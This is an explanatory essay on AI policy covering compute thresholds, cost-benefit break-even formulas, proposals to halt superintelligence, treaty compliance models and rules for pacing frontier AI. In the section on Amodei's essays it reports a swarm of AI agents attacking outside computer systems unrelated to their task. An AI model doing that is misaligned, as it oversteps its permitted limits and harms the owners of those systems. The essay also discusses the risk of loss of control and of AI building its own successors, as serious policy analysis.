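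The formula is less useful if danger rises slowly with compute. If a lawmaker overestimates the cost of the duties by a factor of ten, the threshold ends up ten times too high when danger rises in proportion to compute, but a hundred times too high when it takes a hundred times the compute to make danger ten times as likely. If danger doesn't rise with compute at all, a compute threshold is pointless.

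### Can 10^25 and 10^26 both be right?

Europe imposes heavier duties than California, so if cost were the only consideration, Europe's threshold should be higher. It is lower, so both thresholds can be right only if some other consideration outweighs cost.

It could be the size of the harm or the effectiveness of the duties. Suppose danger rises in proportion to compute, so that a model at 10^25 is a tenth as likely to cause harm as one at 10^26. The European break-even probability then has to be a tenth of the Californian one. These illustrative inputs would produce that result:

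| | Cost per model | Effectiveness | Harm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 10^26 | $1 million | 10% | $1 billion | 1% |
| EU, 10^25 | $5 million | 25% | $20 billion | 0.1% |

Assuming a larger harm for Europe is defensible, since the EU has more than ten times California's population and its definition of systemic risk includes damage to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The EU's duties may also be more effective because its fines are much larger. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

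Timing may also explain the difference. The European threshold dates from 2023 and the Californian one from 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The two thresholds may therefore have been about equally close to the frontier when lawmakers chose them.

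However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *Beyond Training* both note that President Biden's executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023, for a duty to report to the government. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) In the same year, then, the American threshold was ten times the European one and triggered a lighter duty, whereas the formula gives a lower threshold for a lighter duty if the other inputs are equal. Both thresholds can be reasonable, but it seems unlikely that anyone derived either from an estimate of danger.

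### How well compute predicts danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called training compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with what models can do, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. But the paper also called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and said regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. The AI researcher Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds on similar grounds the same year.

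*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to its risk. A very capable model may be safe because its developer guards it well, and a small model built for biology may be dangerous despite using far less compute.

Compute isn't a good guide to a model's size, either. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the lower European threshold of 10^23, while one with 600 million parameters is above it because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

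The first step has probably become less reliable since 2024, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the amount needed halves every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 10^25 by early 2027. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Developers can also build a powerful model while staying under the line. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four techniques for doing so:

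- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- using more computation when the model runs.

The Commission's counting rules partly address this, because a developer who starts from another model's parameters must include the compute that went into them. The rules don't cover computation during use. A model that works on a problem for hours may solve what it could not solve in seconds, but its training total stays the same. The danger then depends partly on how much computing power a user can afford, which nobody knows when the developer files its estimate. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are still a useful first screen for models at the training stage but cannot govern what happens afterwards.

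*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. It defines frontier AI by performance instead, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That is closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't be sure of a model's test scores before training it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats every threshold as a compromise of this sort between what deserves regulation and what regulators can measure. (SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million.)

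### Light duties and heavy ones

Whether a poor proxy for risk is good enough depends on what a rule requires for the models it covers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that compute can be a poor predictor of risk but defend thresholds for what they call process regulation, meaning rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register a model or document its risks. If a registration rule covers a model that poses little risk, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they consider negligible next to the risks from AI. For substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by blocking a release, Casper and colleagues want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can change over time.

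The formula supports most of this. The costs and effectiveness below are illustrative.

| Duty | Cost per model | Effectiveness | Break-even probability, $500 million harm | Break-even probability, $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | $50,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Testing and risk assessment | $1 million | 10% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Six-month delay in release | $500 million | 50% | None, since the delay costs more than it could save | 1 in 1,000 |

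Even for the trillion-dollar harm, the probability needed to justify the delay is 100 times as high as the probability needed to justify testing. Someone who thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that harm should support testing and oppose the delay.

The defense by Casper and colleagues is weakest on effectiveness, because paperwork prevents nothing by itself. If registration were only 0.1% effective, its break-even probability for the smaller harm would be 10%, five times that of testing. Registration is useful only if the government might learn something from it and act on it, just as a medical test is useful only if some result would change the treatment. Casper and colleagues would probably agree, since their main argument for process rules is that governments need the information to decide on stricter ones.

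It is also hard to say how much safety these duties add. The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law costs those companies little extra, but it also adds little safety beyond holding them to their promises and making other developers catch up. A low cost therefore doesn't guarantee a low break-even probability.

Some proposals use compute thresholds to impose much heavier duties. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The paper defends this as a light burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out such training, once or twice a year, and the threshold would rise to keep it that way. This limits the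 total cost but doesn't lower the probability at which covering any one model breaks even, and being refused permission to train could cost a developer far more than producing a safety report. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead at all. The table suggests the same, because the proxy has to be more accurate when mistakes cost more.

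### How many models each line covers

When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Counts for the 10^25 threshold are less consistent. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported that Epoch AI's data showed more than 30 models above the threshold on 8 May 2026, up from about 12 in late April. But its *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed*, from about the same time, gives 12. The two figures probably come from different lists, since developers are unlikely to have trained 18 such models in two weeks. In April, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were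 likely to pass the threshold within months.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no model has reached the threshold of 10^26 operations and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models. The second claim cannot be right if a dozen or more models have passed 10^25, which is only one order of magnitude lower. If frontier training used about 10^25 operations in 2023 and that figure has doubled every six months since, the largest models passed 10^26 in 2025.

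These counts help check whether the break-even probabilities are plausible. If 30 models each had at least a 2% chance of causing a $500 million harm, we should expect at least 0.6 such disasters from the group. Anyone who finds that too pessimistic can still support the threshold, but only by assuming that the duties are cheaper or work better than in the illustration, or that the harm would be larger. For a $1 trillion harm, the break-even probability for testing is 1 in 100,000 per model, or about 1 in 3,300 for all 30 together. Covering this many models is therefore much easier to justify for very large disasters than for ones that only just meet California's definition.

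### Raising or lowering the threshold

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio have also supported revising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for this year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

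Progress in algorithms seems to be a reason to lower the threshold if a model is dangerous because of what it can do, such as help somebody make a biological weapon, since better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable. But the danger may come mostly from being ahead of everyone else, because society learns to defend itself against older capabilities. In that case, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP becomes less worrying each year, and the threshold should go up.

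European law reflects the second view. It defines the capabilities that create systemic risk as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't interpret this as a fixed level. The California Legislature also aimed SB 53 at the frontier, but it warned that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

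By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating the definition of a frontier model. The law requires it to consider whether developers can know before training that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. Both considerations favor keeping some compute threshold, even if the number changes.

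## Halting the development of superintelligence

Some people think tests and reports are much too weak a response to the most advanced AI. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work. The halt could last for a fixed time or until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. In this section, "catastrophe" means human extinction unless a source defines it more broadly.

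If superintelligence would cure diseases and slow aging, some people who could have lived will die during a halt. These deaths, not lost money, are the main harm of halting. They can be compared directly with the lives a halt might save, without putting a dollar value on either.

### The proposals

The strictest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who treat superintelligence as almost certain to cause human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, though Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

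*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the text of a proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Countries that joined would promise not to build it "by any means". They would also promise not to permit work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take. The paper notes that the case for such a treaty must establish not only the danger but also that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must adopt it now. In its assessment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these last two claims far less fully than for the danger.

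MIRI researchers have also written a detailed draft for governments, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They call its numerical limits their best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. They prefer the agreement to a race, though they accept that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule.

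Plan A is less absolute. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the main dates: the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

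- slow AI research enough to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems;
- make developers publish how they train their models;
- let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders;
- destroy the data centers built since the deal if the deal breaks down, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. According to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, he has already changed his estimate. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he thinks every alternative is worse. The chance of adoption matters to campaigners, who must choose between working for this plan and working for a more modest one that is more likely to pass, but it doesn't affect whether the plan would be worth adopting.

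### Launching now or never

Bostrom asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for superintelligence. He answered from the person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal standpoint also counts everyone who might live later, and he left it for future work.

He began with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could hold everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

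*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom's later models allow for people who give less weight to distant years, expect life to be better after the launch, or value each extra year less than the one before. The last three rows below are illustrations, calculated by applying his formulas for these cases to the same now-or-never choice.

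| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, all weighted equally | 97% |
| 60 years of life, all weighted equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72% |
| The same, with each extra year worth somewhat less | 61% |

Discounting future years makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 years and 40 years count as about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the one people already have. The 97% figure depends on giving full weight to years that are centuries away.

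A permanent ban is the "never" option. Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure of doom that they could probably support one even at the 97% threshold. Someone who uses a 3% discount rate and expects no improvement in the quality of life could support one if the risk of doom were 45%.

### The cost of a year's delay

Most proposals are for a delay, which is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. If, for illustration, superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. The delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points.

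This assumption favors launching early, because no technology would stop every death on its first day. The required reduction is also smaller when the risk is high. At a 50% risk, half of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so a reduction of about 0.38 points is enough.

A year-long halt breaks even if it saves as many of the people alive today as die because of the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10% needs the halt to remove about 7% of that risk to break even. At a risk of 1%, it has to remove three quarters, which is a lot to expect from one year of research. If the risk is below 0.76%, no year-long halt can break even.

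The same method gives a threshold for Plan A. At current death rates, about 7.6% of people would die during a ten-year delay. If the plan leaves a 15% risk of extinction, then about 79% of today's population would live to benefit (0.924 × 0.85). Fewer would live to benefit from a race if its risk of extinction is above 21%. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI in a race, so Plan A easily meets the threshold on his estimate. A skeptic who puts the risk of a race at 10% should reject Plan A unless it would bring the risk below about 3%.

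The 21% figure is probably too high, because Plan A would allow very capable AI in the early 2030s, and some of that AI would presumably save lives. Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" may also include outcomes that leave people alive.

### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculated the best length of delay. In this model, safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, so an initial risk *p*₀ falls to *p*₀(1 − *g*)^*t* after *t* years. Meanwhile people die at a yearly rate *m*₀, which drops to *m*₁ after a successful launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

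(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

If the risk is already below this level, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom set *m*₀ to 1/40 and *m*₁ to 1/1,400 to match the life expectancies above. With those values and no discounting, his formula gives the following delays in years.

| Initial risk | 1% safety progress a year | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
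| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In the 50% row, an early launch is best when progress is either very slow or very fast. At 1% progress, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a point, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, a loss of 1.25 points. At 90% progress, the risk falls to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, when too little risk remains to justify more deaths from waiting. The best wait is longest at rates in between, where each year lowers the risk enough to justify the delay but still leaves much of it to remove. This pattern doesn't hold when the initial risk is extremely high, because an early launch is then so unlikely to go well that even slow progress justifies waiting decades.

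The best time to launch superintelligence can still be very dangerous. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety progress reduces it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting until then gives people a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 if they launch at once.

Bostrom's model assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of 0.76%. He chose a constant rate that would give people 40 more years on average, but most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. At the real rate, waiting a year in the slow-progress example loses 0.38 points and gains half a point, so waiting is better. The model therefore exaggerates the loss from short delays, and some of its "launch now" results would change with realistic ages.

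Discounting also lengthens the delays, especially when progress is slow. At a 3% discount rate and a 50% initial risk, the best delay rises from 0 to 29 years if progress is 1% a year, rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years if it is 5%, and hardly changes if it is 50%. However, if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

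#### When to pause

How much a year of waiting achieves may also depend on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general human-level work, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He assumes rapid progress for weeks or months, slower progress for some years, and very little after that. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

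If he is right, the MIRI agreement would halt development at the wrong time, when each year of delay adds relatively little safety. Plan A fits his advice better because its full pause comes after AI has reached the level of top experts. But it also slows the approach, which conflicts with the "swift" half of his advice. Kokotajlo would answer that a race leaves no time for a careful pause at the end, and he doubts that even a year would be enough to solve the problem.

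In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. They do best by launching soon after good results and waiting after bad ones, so no launch date set in advance is best.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, or drive the work into secret programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and a temporary one might become permanent. All of these lower the effectiveness of a halt in the break-even formula, and some could make it negative.

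### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If these people count, the loss that a year's delay might prevent is much larger, while the number of lives lost to the delay is still 62 million.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes one of Bostrom's own earlier papers, which in 2013 valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives. Dividing the lives by the reduction gives at least 10 quadrillion (10^16) lives at stake. The table compares that number with a count of only the living and with an illustrative middle case.

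| Who counts | Break-even reduction in extinction risk for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people alive today | 1 in 130 (0.76 percentage points) |
| The living and 100 billion future people | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10 quadrillion people | 1 in 160 million |

The threshold falls by a factor of more than a million from the top row to the bottom. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore disagree about a halt. Suppose both think the risk of extinction is 10%, and that a year's halt would remove a hundredth of it, or 0.1 percentage points. Someone who counts only the living should oppose the halt, while someone who also counts 100 billion future people should support it.

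A halt isn't always best from the impersonal standpoint. A pause that became permanent could deprive future people of most of what they might have had, and other dangers continue during any pause. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from other causes. If that risk is very low, the wait can be long.

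### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström thinks it reckless to publish the person-affecting half of the argument and leave the rest for later. He also objects that Bostrom counts the years and quality of people's lives but mostly ignores what they want. Many living people care about what happens after they die, so even a standpoint limited to the living should give future generations some weight. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence.

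This seems to be a valid objection to using the thresholds as policy. But Häggström also objects that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's models, even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year, so that waiting is almost useless.

One reader of the paper found a more uncomfortable problem. Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than a certainty that 97% of people die and the rest live very long lives. Almost everybody would call the certain death of 97% of people monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about the future should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the other outcome leaves about 250 million survivors who could rebuild.

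Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In reply to the reader, he said the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the expected outcomes are the same. His defense is fair for the simple model, but the objection still applies to his later models, which also treat a chance of extinction as equivalent to an expected number of deaths.

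Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that good anti-aging treatments from another source could justify much longer delays, since people could then live through them. His comparison with risky surgery for a fatal disease is weaker if a safer treatment might arrive first.

Some people have named a threshold without using a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog in 2023 that he might accept up to a 2% risk of existential catastrophe for humanity to learn the answers to its greatest questions. He called this limit his "Faust parameter". Bostrom mentions others who think that a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation is plainly too high. These numbers are limits on the risk a person would tolerate, not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. The benefits also differ, since Aaronson's 2% is for knowledge and Bostrom's 97%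 is for 1,400 years of life.

### Whether rivals would comply

A supporter of an international halt must also believe that the other countries will keep to it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a one-year halt lowers the risk by 3 points if everyone complies, but raises it by 1 point if somebody cheats and sets off a more dangerous race. If the delay costs 0.76 points either way, the halt breaks even when the chance of compliance is 44%. Someone could be very worried about AI and oppose the halt because they think that chance is lower. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who worry about losing ground to a foreign program.)

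Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", asked when two rival powers would each prefer to comply. The guarantees are security devices on AI chips that could prove how a country has used the chips, or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie gave a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if

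*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Here *U* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *w* is below 74%. They think inspections could detect cheating fast enough to keep *w* below that threshold, since a side caught as soon as it cheats has about an even chance of winning.

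They also state that if *d* is greater than 1/*U*, the agreement is stable however likely the cheat is to win. But setting *w* to 1 in their inequality gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/*U*, which for *U* = 1.5 is 33% instead of 67%. The correction makes agreements look more stable when winning is worth less than twice as much as cooperating, and less stable when it is worth more.

In this formula, *d* is each government's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe, not that of treaty supporters. If a rival government values winning at 2 and puts the risk at 1%, it will cheat whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above about 51%. If it puts the risk at 50%, it never benefits from cheating. Persuading a rival that AI is dangerous could therefore help a treaty as much as inspecting the rival's data centers. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model makes agreements look somewhat too stable when the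 danger is low, because a state would presumably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed.

#### Why an agreement may not last

Gan argues that a pause gets harder to sustain even if both sides comply at first. In his main example, a follower is six months behind a leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

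If both countries pause but keep adding chips, a secret program that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up sooner. Catch-up takes 8.6 months if the cheating starts one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. This leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, so inspectors have to work harder.

To find when deterring cheating becomes too expensive, Gan gave each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1 for racing, and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A country that is caught cheating in time ends up in a race. Deterrence then requires inspections that produce ln(2.2/1.5) / *T* findings a month, where *T* is the number of months available to respond, 2.2 is the gain from successful cheating over racing, and 1.5 is the gain from cooperating over racing. Each country will accept inspection costs of up to 1.5. Gan set the cost at 27 times the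 number of findings a month, which limits inspections to 0.056 findings a month. The required rate reaches that limit when *T* falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
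| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never |

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts. Their direction is more believable, and it suggests that long pauses between near-equal rivals would be hard to sustain. Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any in the table. Its fourth principle, destroying new data centers if the deal fails, might help, because growth in computing power shortens the response time. But a party that cheated could use the new chips until somebody noticed.

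Inspections are attractive because the stakes are high. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, assuming that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's program. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79%, because the second country's program still has to go through the dangerous stage.

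Gan's results also complicate the idea that fear stops countries from cheating. Aarne and Petrie assume that when one side cheats, the other will race. But if racing has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader may prefer to keep waiting, and a rival who expects this has little reason to fear being caught. When Gan used those higher risks, the threat to restart became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation was no longer worthwhile after month 10.4. When he used much lower risks, the agreement hardly lasted because the countries had too little to gain. An agreement of this kind needs a danger great enough to justify inspections, but not so great that countries would be afraid to respond to cheating.

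Inspectors also have to know where to look. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare, and checking them might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. One reader of the AI Futures Project's Plan A objected that somebody may discover how to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspecting data centers would not reveal. This reader, who puts the chance of extinction or lost control at 98% if research continues as it has, wants to restrict the sharing of AI discoveries. Plan A would instead require developers to publish their methods. The AI Futures Project replied that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Its scenario includes a stricter "Plan S", meant to delay superintelligence by decades, which the group says might be better than Plan A.

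## Slowing AI development by rule

Governments could also slow frontier AI development without stopping it, an approach known as pacing. The idea spread quickly in 2026. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

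As with a halt, the benefit of a slowdown depends on how much people can reduce the danger in the extra time. In this section, "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, whether or not it kills everyone.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

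Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of the five, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors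 without human intervention or understanding.

Anthropic has taken two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

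### How much time the waits would buy

A 60-day wait could delay advanced AI by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model, or by more, because each delayed model also delays the ones built with its help. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the net effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a different rule, which would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

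The last column of the table is an illustration based on the earlier estimate that, if superintelligence would have prevented every death, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths as raising the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points.

| Rule | Estimated delay to the most advanced AI | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days | 0.005 points |
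| 14-day wait after every new model | 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 points |
| 15% cap on capability research, from January 2027 | About a year | 0.76 points |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% needs the 60–90-day wait to remove only 2–3% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% needs the wait to remove 20–33%.

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls it "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. Both descriptions can be right, since a delay may erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The main benefit may be the work Anthropic wants to do during the six weeks to protect the new model against theft and improve its alignment.

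Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found similar delays of about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They point out that both are far shorter than the "year or two" Amodei wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Amodei's proposal therefore fits his argument only if the agency lengthens the waits considerably or the rest of the law causes most of the delay.

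Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a harsher verdict with simpler arithmetic. If the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation delays it by 84 days. This is longer than the delay estimated with the forecasting model, because Häggström generously assumed that no progress happens during the waits.

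All these delays are small compared with the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted their model to assume that AI improves more slowly at the parts of research that are hard to check. This change moved the forecast arrival of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029, a longer delay than any rule in the table would cause.

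### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* was published in August, before either of Amodei's essays. It lists four rules that the US government could impose:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, for example because they must use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
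3. **A lag.** Companies may use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research.
4. **A risk cap.** Each company must keep the existential risk it creates below a limit, such as 1% a month. Independent assessors with access to the company estimate the risk.

The group would begin with the pause, then adopt either the second or third option, and adopt the cap last because it takes the most preparation. The safety research in the second option would have to be public because regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research, and a company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety research if competitors can read the results.

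Unlike the first three rules, which limit what companies do however large the danger turns out to be, the cap limits the danger itself, so a company could move faster by making its systems safer. The cap is also the only option that includes a probability, so one can calculate how much risk the government would be accepting.

### What 1% a month allows

If *n* companies each create a risk of exactly 1% a month for *t* months, and the risks are independent, the total risk is

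1 − 0.99^(*n* × *t*)

| Companies | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 78% |

The total would be lower if the companies usually stayed well below the cap, or if their risks overlapped, for instance because every company relied on the same faulty safety method. But a cap for each company lets the total grow whenever another company joins the race. To hold the total to 10% over 30 months, three companies would each need a cap of about 0.12% a month.

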